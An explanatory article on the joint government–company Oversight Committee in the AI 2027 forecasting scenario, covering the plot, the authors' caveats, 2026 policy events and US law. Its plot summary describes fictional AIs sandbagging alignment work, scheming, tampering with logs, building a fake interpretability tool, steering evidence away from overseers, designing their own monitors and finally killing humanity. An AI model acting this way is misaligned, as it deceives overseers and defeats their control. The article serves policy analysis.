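# The joint government–company Oversight Committee in the AI 2027 scenario

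## The AI 2027 scenario and the committee's place in it

*AI 2027* is a scenario, written as a dated history of the future, in which artificial intelligence overtakes human ability within about three years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it on 3 April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows one fictional American company from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. In October 2027 of the story, the US government joins the company's management through an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The committee must immediately decide whether the company keeps using an AI that the company's safety researchers distrust. In one of the two endings, the committee's members go on to control a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which gives them, in the words of the AI Futures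 Project, "power over the fate of humanity".

### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who published a similar, shorter scenario in 2021. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

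The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. The web edition credits about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing rehearsals of a crisis) and comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in each of AI governance and technical AI work.

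Interviewed by Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland distinguished the scenario's broad claims from its details. On timing, misalignment and government involvement, the team tried to write down what they thought most likely. They then added details that they knew were individually improbable, because a concrete story gives other people something to dispute and build on. Lifland also pointed out that a story built from the most likely event of each month would be too calm. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three, assuming the months are independent.

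The scenario's broad forecast includes the US government helping to run the leading AI company by late 2027. The joint committee and the amended defence contract it operates under are details, and the AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that it chose the type of contract to be concrete and had little confidence in the choice. The forecast is also less certain because everything the committee does happens from 2027 onwards. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded, since it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research itself in the scenario, and they allow that events could then run up to five times slower or faster than they depict.

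### The story up to October 2027

The scenario centres on OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever American firm leads the field and is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The Chinese state merges the country's best AI researchers into a collective led by DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese counterpart. AI 2027 uses invented names for both companies to avoid singling out a real one.

OpenBrain trains a numbered series of AI systems and writes a Spec for them, a document that sets out the goals, rules and principles they should follow. Real companies have such documents too. OpenAI uses the same word, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. OpenBrain can train an AI on the Spec but cannot look inside the AI to check what it has learned. An AI that had absorbed the Spec would behave well, but so would one that followed it only while doing so served some other goal.

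An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. In the scenario, misalignment grows out of ordinary training. OpenBrain mostly rewards its systems for succeeding at hard tasks. It can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer, so elsewhere the systems learn to appear honest. Agent-3 flatters people and makes experimental results look better than they are. Agent-4's misalignment is more serious because it recognises that its aims conflict with the company's and schemes to protect them. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as one specific hypothesis in a field without consensus, and they warn that describing what an AI "likes" risks anthropomorphism.

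In the scenario, OpenBrain bets on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026, it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with its AI systems than its staff could alone. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system. The theft gives DeepCent a strong model to work from, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. A month later, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which can outperform the best human programmers. Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies, thinking at about 50 times human speed, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

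Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, then adds random noise to copies of the newer system, and their performance on some alignment tasks (work on giving AIs the intended goals) improves. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover that the task gives no reason for. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until they know more, but the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and the company's leaders hesitate.

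In October a whistleblower passes the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. After a year of being surprised by the speed of progress, the White House now fears both the AI and the company that owns it. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. The worried researchers ask the new committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, while other researchers and executives argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The scenario then splits into two branches.

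### The committee in the two endings

The committee appears only a few times in the scenario. It votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in the race ending and to slow down in the slowdown ending.

| Date in the story | Ending | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Both | The White House creates the committee by amending OpenBrain's contract |
| October 2027 | Both | The committee votes on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 |
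| November 2027 | Race | Agent-5 controls the evidence that reaches the committee |
| November 2027 | Slowdown | Leaders of rival companies and the President join; changes to the Spec now need the committee's approval |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | The President consults the committee, then chooses to try to defeat China |
| March 2028 | Slowdown | The committee gives both major parties equal access to its AI for the election |
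| September 2028 | Slowdown | The Vice President defends the committee against a rival who wants Congress to control the AI |
| 2030, in an appendix | Slowdown | The authors leave open whether the committee gives up its power or keeps it |

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches isolated copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and shuts the system down. It replaces Agent-4 with an AI that reasons in readable English, then builds a series of more capable successors. Meanwhile, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industrial resources to national defence, to move most of the computing power of five trailing companies to OpenBrain. By April 2028 the project has a superintelligence that answers to the committee. A treaty with China, a fair election and great prosperity follow. Although this is the hopeful branch, the AI Futures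 Project labels its final stage "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" in the timeline that accompanies its summary. The summary says that, "thankfully", the members mostly put their power to good use.

The committee's role is much shorter in the race ending. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain adjusts the Spec and does some quick retraining, which removes the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November 2027, Agent-5 can learn from the company's internal messages and email, and it is better at office politics than any group of humans. It can predict what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and it ensures that none turns up. It also creates false reassurance, for example with a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly reads an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate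 results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

The committee is "jubilant" at what Agent-5 offers, and OpenBrain grants the AI more autonomy in areas from product development to military research, without anyone bribing a member or breaking a rule. The company still has a monitoring system, but Agent-5 designed much of it. Of the three older AIs that do the monitoring, two are obsolete and the third is Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members were easy to persuade because they had already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad had happened since. They say the story would hold even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems right for the lobbying but is less convincing for the fake tool, which has to get past specialists looking for exactly this kind of trick.

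The committee plays no part in the race ending after November. When China offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders advise the President against it and he agrees. The scenario mentions no committee discussion of the offer. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. A footnote mentions the committee again in connection with C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, which imagined a group called the Conditioners with the power to shape all later generations as they please. According to the footnote, the Conditioners are the copies of Agent-4 and their Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the other ending.

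### What the authors do and do not claim

The two endings do not have the same standing as forecasts. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and looked for the most likely route to a future in which humans stay in control. The AI Futures Project found this second ending harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. Lifland told Filan that the team had tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if two or three months of delay were too little to solve alignment, but could not make it realistic.

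This affects how far readers can treat the committee as a prediction. The committee is created in the part of the story that both endings share. Its later role as a governing body, with powers over the Spec and rules for elections, appears only in the branch that the authors were steering towards a good result.

The authors recommend neither ending. They think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they reject many other decisions in both branches, and they describe the slowdown ending as muddling through with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". The AI Futures Project also denies that it is trying to make its prediction come true: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" It later made a proposal of its own. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, force more transparency from AI companies,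 and spread power across more companies and countries. The committee in the slowdown ending does nearly the opposite of spreading power, since it gathers the leading American projects under one small body. The disclaimers matter because the scenario has had powerful readers, including Vice President JD Vance, as Axios also reports.

The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of AI that matches human experts across the board. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The story places an earlier milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, in March 2027, but Lifland's median for it was 2030. Many readers missed this distinction or never saw it. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus treated a later date from one of the authors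 as the collapse of the whole forecast, which he regards as a work of fiction. The dates have since moved earlier again, towards the original ones. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

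In its latest update, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimates that real progress has run at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75%. The project now assumes in these forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any government action to slow it, including a vote like the committee's.

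The same update records a missed prediction that bears on the committee. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors, who say they are not China experts, have seen no sign of this. They estimate that China is actually about seven months behind, close to the six months they had predicted for that date. The scenario's two-month gap in October 2027 depends on the merger and on the later theft of Agent-2, so for now the race with China that weighs on the committee's vote is less close in reality than in the scenario.

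## The conditions that bring the committee into being

The whistleblower's leak in October 2027 triggers the committee's creation, but the White House has been moving towards it since February. That month OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to defence and security officials, and someone raises the idea of nationalising the company. A staffer's memo gives the President options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers, who are tech industry leaders, say a takeover would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. After the theft of Agent-2, the government increases its control over the company. By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and in August wiretaps on employees expose the last Chinese spy.

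In August the President also begins to worry about the AIs themselves. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, he asks whether they are entirely on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that its systems have passed extensive tests and are fully obedient. The memo that leaks two months later is about a newer system, but it makes that assurance look worthless.

OpenBrain is unpopular well before the leak. In July, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The *New York Times* then reports that a secret OpenBrain AI could help make biological weapons and automate most white-collar jobs, and that its own developers are suspicious of it. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify the anger, and one in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem. The economic damage so far is modest. AI Futures Project puts the rise in unemployment at one percentage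 point over twelve months, which is within the historic range, so the backlash seems to come mostly from fear of what AI will do next.

Congress subpoenas administration officials as well as OpenBrain's executives and alignment researchers. The White House has known about the company's AIs all year and must now explain what it did about them. The committee serves partly to manage this crisis, and the White House tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has established much-needed oversight.

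In AI 2027, the White House has three worries: misalignment, the concentration of power in a private company, and ordinary concerns such as job losses. Giving the government a seat in management addresses the worry about private power most directly. A footnote to the slowdown ending describes a President who objects that the AIs obey a CEO and thinks, "Nobody voted for him." The seat also lets officials take part in decisions about an AI suspected of misalignment. It does not obviously help people who are losing their jobs, so that part of the backlash explains why the White House acts but not why it chooses a committee.

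Other responses were possible, including a new law, an outside regulator or a new CEO. Events lead to a joint committee only if one company is well ahead of its rivals, the executive branch wants a share in running that company, and the company yields.

### One company well ahead

The committee manages one company, OpenBrain, and can decide the course of American AI only because the other companies in the scenario don't matter much. In July 2027 the trailing American firms release systems nearly as capable as what OpenBrain had in January. They press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but it has enough support from the President to prevent this.

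Critics of the scenario object that the real race has no such front-runner. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. Several companies with different cultures now compete closely, and knowledge passes between them when researchers change employers, publish results or talk at parties.

The authors' main reply is that leads will widen once AI does the research, because the company with the best AI can use it to build the next one. In the scenario, AI multiplies the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 25 in August 2027 and DeepCent's by 10. That month, OpenBrain makes 25 months' worth of progress at the old human pace and DeepCent makes ten, so the gap grows by 15 months' worth. An American rival with weaker AI would fall behind in the same way.

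A constant delay becomes more serious as research accelerates. A rival that reaches each level one month after OpenBrain is ten months' worth of algorithmic progress behind in June, when the multiplier is 10, and more than four years' worth behind by September, when it is 50.

The arithmetic works, but it assumes that ideas largely stop leaking. In the scenario's May 2027, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The clearances and wiretaps then close some of these routes. If AI 2027 is right about the widening gap, the government's own security measures help produce the lone leading company it later wants to control.

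The authors also suggest that the race is unusually close at present, and that a lead of a couple of months would be a return to normal. That would still be shorter than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its American rivals in the scenario.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures, 2026) explores what happens to the committee if the race stays close, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026 and seemed likely to continue. In this scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which enter 2027 only one month behind. Military and intelligence personnel join the security teams of all three companies. Under pressure to earn money, the companies also release powerful AIs sooner, which lets the public see them fail. In early summer, a NeuroMorph system updates the software that dispenses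 medication in a hospital network and removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die.

The White House responds by placing more federal staff in oversight positions at each company. Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for national security tests. It also provides $1.5 billion for research on interpreting and controlling AI. Congress achieves nothing comparable in AI 2027.

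The Oversight Committee does not yet exist when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. Agent-4 tampers with its logs and makes the results unclear, but officials still judge it more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The committee forms in November. By then China has moved ahead, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The committee is made up of government employees and company leaders, and it takes charge of every decision that matters for national security. America's closest allies later receive seats with votes on a few high-stakes questions.

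Close competition thus delays the committee in this version without preventing it. At first the government exercises control over three companies through federal staff, a statute and presidential orders. A joint committee becomes useful only after the President has concentrated the computing power in one place, and by then he has already made alone the decision about Agent-4 that the committee makes in AI 2027. But AI Futures also assume slightly easier alignment and a somewhat more competent government in this version, and either change, rather than close competition, could account for the earlier and firmer response.

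### An executive that wants a share in management

The real White House had to respond to AI incidents in 2026, although none involved a system like Agent-4. In one incident, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The government's measures so far do not interfere with how the companies are managed.

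The earliest came in June, when President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before their release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says that a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days for review by a mixed group of administration officials. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were as close to launch as possible, and they had not clearly defined which models posed a national security risk. A review like this would miss Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses only internally and has no plans to launch. In AI 2027, the British government is left out for the same reason. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment.

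On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which the President characterised as corporate "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
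- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The Accord covers more of a company's work than the June scheme, because it applies to training as well as release. It also includes a committee, but the committee belongs to the company and the government has no seat on it. The government appoints no common auditor, and the companies will meet among themselves to develop standards.

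A board committee can still have some power. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. This is closer to the scenario's vote than anything in the Accord, since a small group asked a leading company to wait. But the committee answers to OpenAI's nonprofit and has no officials voting on the President's behalf, and the requested delays were for models being prepared for public release.

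The "Super Intelligence Force" has the opposite composition. Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and lists Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth among the members. These are roughly the people one would expect on the government side of an Oversight Committee. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), however, places the companies among the groups that the Force consults, along with consumers and religious organisations. The Force is to coordinate federal policy and send the President a report within 120 days, by February 2027.

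Clayton wants the public to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". The phrase implies that the government stands outside the companies and can demand answers but takes no part in their decisions. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force began by telling AI companies to report incidents and is considering whether the law should require them to. Clayton says that after the visa applications came to light, officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. He does not describe any attempt to decide what Anthropic may train or run.

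Both initiatives continued into December, but neither had become more like a joint committee. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that task force members met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. The government can now point to any deadline a company misses, but the Accord gives it no penalty to impose. The meeting also bears on the assumption of a single leader, because the White House was dealing with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX at the same time, and none of them had OpenBrain's special position.

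The administration's statements also suggest that it does not favour joint management. Trump has said that regulation should not "stifle" AI development. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them at the signing of the Accord. Some Democrats in Congress want more than this. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

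One sign of interest in a deeper stake came in June, when Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentioned that senior officials had reportedly discussed acquiring shares in major AI companies, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated the idea of giving some to the government. Shares can carry votes, so government shareholding would have been a more natural start for joint management than an accord on audits. The Accord that followed in September contains only safety commitments.

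All this weakens the scenario's second condition but doesn't refute it. The President in AI 2027 is just as reluctant in February 2027, when he rejects nationalisation on his advisers' advice. He changes course after months of astonishing progress, a public scandal and subpoenas to his own staff. The events of 2026 show how this administration treats moderate incidents, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do if a company's own researchers said that the country's most important AI was working against them.

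Pressure from Congress could also grow. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, expects them to open investigations once they take their seats in January. AI Futures Project attributes Congress's weakness in the scenario partly to its deference to the President, and an opposition majority is less likely to defer. The White House would then have more reason to show that it is in control of AI. Congress would also have the votes to hold hearings on a committee set up by contract, or to propose a different body.

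### A company that gives way

The committee is created through a change to OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department, so OpenBrain has to agree to it. Its reason for agreeing dates from February, when it decides to keep the executive branch well informed because that is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". AI Futures Project adds that the White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down competitors. By August the possible reward is much larger, because officials have a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

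OpenBrain's leaders also give up fairly little by accepting the committee. They keep their jobs and sit on it beside the officials. The CEO pretends to be neutral on Agent-4 and proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The committee may even be useful to him, because the government will share the blame if things go wrong.

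The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests from employees. In a real precedent, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. That threat worked because OpenAI could not have carried on without those people, whereas OpenBrain nearly could. In May 2027, losing staff who fail their security checks already sets OpenBrain back only somewhat. In June most of the human employees can no longer contribute anything useful, and by September they can barely follow what the AIs are doing. Employee anger also doesn't always stop a company from working with the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in 2026 that enraged some of its staff.

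The protests alone are therefore a weak explanation. It is more plausible that the President's advisers would repeat their warning that nationalizing OpenBrain would destroy what makes it valuable, and that a White House afraid of losing its two-month lead over DeepCent would not want a leadership crisis at its only leading company. The scenario doesn't state this, but its premises support it.

The companies' conduct in 2026 partly supports the idea that they would rather accommodate the White House than fight it. All six signed the Accord and agreed to its deadlines, and Altman raised the possibility of handing over shares before anyone had forced him to. But these were small concessions. None required a company to let officials vote on whether it could use its best model, so they are weak evidence of how the companies would respond to that demand.

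The scenario's conditions also work against one another. A company as far ahead as OpenBrain can bargain hard because the government has no alternative. If its rivals are only a month behind, the President can turn to one of them, as he does when he moves OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The government can then impose its terms more easily, but it has several companies to supervise, and a seat in the management of one would leave the others free to race ahead.

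## The legal means of putting officials inside a private company

OpenBrain's consent matters legally as well as politically, because neither of the two legal instruments in the scenario gives officials a vote in a company's decisions unless the company agrees. A flexible defence contract creates the Oversight Committee, and the government later uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain.

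### The contract that creates the committee

In the scenario, the Defense Department starts buying much more from OpenBrain in late 2026, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The AI Futures Project tentatively chose an Other Transaction agreement (OTA) with a "DX" rating for the contract, which OpenBrain announces quietly. The scenario doesn't describe the terms of the October 2027 amendment that establishes the committee, including how far the committee's authority extends or what happens if the company ignores a vote.

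An OTA is a binding contract exempt from many federal procurement laws. The Defense Department can generally use OTAs for research, prototypes, and production of successful prototypes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the parties negotiate from a "blank sheet of paper" instead of using standard federal terms. This attracts companies that would otherwise avoid government work, but it risks reducing accountability and transparency.

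OpenBrain would probably qualify for a prototype OTA, because the department can meet one of the law's four alternative conditions by including a company from outside the traditional defence industry. GAO counts even Microsoft as such a company. The word "prototype" also covers new uses of commercial technology for defence. For a prototype project worth more than $500 million, the department's leaders must state in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives, and must inform Congress. OTAs can be very large. The Army originally gave Microsoft a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets.

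*AI 2027*'s tentative choice of an OTA as the contract still looks sound. The department committed $1.8 billion through OTAs in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the President ordered the department to prefer OTAs for its acquisitions. Two months later the department awarded OpenAI a prototype OTA worth up to $200 million.

The DX rating belongs to a separate system, which the government runs under the Defense Production Act to decide whose orders suppliers must fill first. A DX order takes precedence over commercial orders and over defence orders with the lower "DO" rating. OpenBrain might therefore receive chips or power equipment before its competitors, but the rating gives officials no say in how the company is managed.

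It is less clear that an OTA could support the Oversight Committee. The Congressional Research Service notes that the parties can structure an OTA as a joint venture or partnership, so a joint committee to manage one research project seems quite possible. But the Oversight Committee decides whether OpenBrain may use its best AI for any of its work. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), a paper from a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, points out that the statutes still tie OTAs to research or prototype projects, and offers wider authority from Congress as one option. Government lawyers could argue that everything OpenBrain does is one research project. Opponents could answer that the government was no longer using the contract to buy research, but to govern a company.

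Few people could bring that challenge. A rival can contest some OTA awards, but the rules are scattered across several courts and mostly concern how the department chose its contractor. They aren't designed for a company that objects to what the winner later agreed to.

Once OpenBrain has signed the amendment, the government has only a contractual right. If OpenBrain defied a vote and kept running Agent-4, officials could presumably only withhold payment, end the contract or go to court, unless the amendment gave them a stronger remedy. The committee's authority would then depend largely on how much the company feared losing the government's business and support.

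### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon put this kind of pressure on Anthropic in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to allow unrestricted military use of its AI or risk losing its contract. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that officials also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its products without its approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised concerns about fully autonomous armed drones and AI-assisted mass surveillance. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

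Anthropic refused. According to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, Trump then directed all federal agencies to stop using its tools. Any large customer can do the same. Anthropic lost business, but the Pentagon did not get the access it had demanded. The government could also do without Anthropic, because the company's main competitors were already providing AI for a new internal military network. In the scenario, the White House has no substitute for OpenBrain and would hurt itself if it stopped using the company.

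The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use a product, which is much less than a seat in management. Anthropic still accepted the loss of its federal business rather than agree. This is evidence against the idea that a contract alone could bring a leading AI company under joint control. However, OpenBrain's leaders also gain from their deal, while the Pentagon mainly threatened Anthropic.

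### What the Defense Production Act can compel

In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five trailing rivals. AI 2027 calls this "soft nationalization". AI Futures Project expects "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and doesn't claim that the Act would work against determined opposition. In the story, the executives don't sue, and they accept token payments instead of holding out for astronomical ones. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain.

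Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and complete them before other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and use loans and other incentives to increase production. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is a policy report on a possible government programme to build human-level AI. It suggests that these powers, read literally, would let the President direct so much computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It adds that whether he could do this in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

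None of these powers puts an official in a company's management. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Officials who wanted to stop Agent-4 might try to do so indirectly, by ordering OpenBrain to use its datacentres for other defence work. That would be a new use of the Act, and the officials would still be giving orders from outside the company.

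The original Act did allow the President to requisition property, but Congress let this power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike, without authority from Congress. His commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on behalf of the United States. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful that year, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. OpenBrain's leaders also stay in place under government direction, but the company has agreed to this.

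The Act also needs regular renewal. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026. The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* reports that the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April to approve a bill to modernise the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes awards of the Act's funds in October, but these don't prove that the President could still issue new orders to companies. To use the Act in November 2027, the White House would need Congress to have renewed those powers.

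A bill before the U.S. Congress would stop the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. Even if a court applied this limit to computing power, the limit would come too late to matter in the scenario, because OpenBrain has a superintelligence five months after receiving its rivals' computers.

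If the companies are willing, another part of the Act, which allows "voluntary agreements" between the government and private firms, suits the merger better. Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026, and CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official who wanted the "collective wisdom of all the assembled companies" on supply problems. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* explains that such agreements let firms work together in ways that might otherwise be deemed anti-competitive. The munitions agreements took nine months to prepare, while the White House in AI 2027 has about three months between drawing up its contingency plan and carrying it out.

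A formal order could be useful even if every chief executive agrees to it. A company that gives up its datacentres will break promises to its own customers, and the Act protects companies from damages claims for complying with an order. Shareholders are a harder problem because the chief executives' promise not to sue doesn't bind them, which is a gap in the scenario's explanation. The chief executives give up valuable computing power for a token price and personally gain a share in running OpenBrain, so a shareholder could argue that they breached their duty of loyalty by selling the company's property cheaply for their own benefit. This is an inference from general company law.

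### The committee under US law

No court has ruled on a body like the Oversight Committee. The rules below come from statutes, judgments and government lawyers, but applying them to the committee is inference.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that advise the President or federal agencies and include people from outside the government. It requires these groups to have a public charter, balanced viewpoints and open meetings, although agencies can close a meeting to protect classified information. A committee made up only of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials would have trouble showing that its viewpoints were balanced.

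Groups that consist entirely of federal officials are exempt from the Act. In *In re Cheney* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an outsider counts as a member only if he has a vote, or a veto where the group works by consensus. It therefore rejected campaigners' argument that the Act covered Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because energy lobbyists had effectively belonged to it. OpenBrain's executives vote on the Oversight Committee, so it could not use this exemption.

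The Oversight Committee has a better argument for being outside the Act, which is that it doesn't give advice. The Act's regulations exclude committees that mainly carry out operational functions under a statute or presidential directive, and a committee that manages a company under contract may not be covered at all. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes a *New York Times* report that the White House was discussing a working group of technology executives and officials to examine oversight procedures. That group would probably have to follow the Act's rules on openness because it would only make recommendations, while a committee with the power to shut down Agent-4 might not have to. The Act is more likely to apply to the Oversight Committee when it does give advice, as when the President consults it about China in February 2028.

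The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls how people become officers of the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and later cases that the clause covers people who exercise significant authority under federal law. Principal officers need the President's nomination and the Senate's consent. OpenBrain's executives could vote on their own company's research without an appointment, because that is ordinary corporate power, but they would need one if their votes decided government business, such as how the armed forces use the AI. The committee moves towards government decisions of this kind as OpenBrain's AI becomes more important to the state.

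In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working conditions for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that the law gave companies power over their competitors. *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) concerned Amtrak, the passenger railway, which had helped write performance standards that affected freight companies. The Court decided that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, citing federal control of its board and operations. After the case returned to the appeals court, that court ruled in 2016 that Congress still could not give a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors.

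The Oversight Committee is legally safe on this point as long as it governs only OpenBrain. It would be open to challenge if OpenBrain's executives voted to take other companies' computing power. The scenario avoids this problem, at least formally, because the President negotiates with the rivals and gives the order himself. If he only approved the committee's decision, smaller AI companies without a seat on it would have a stronger case.

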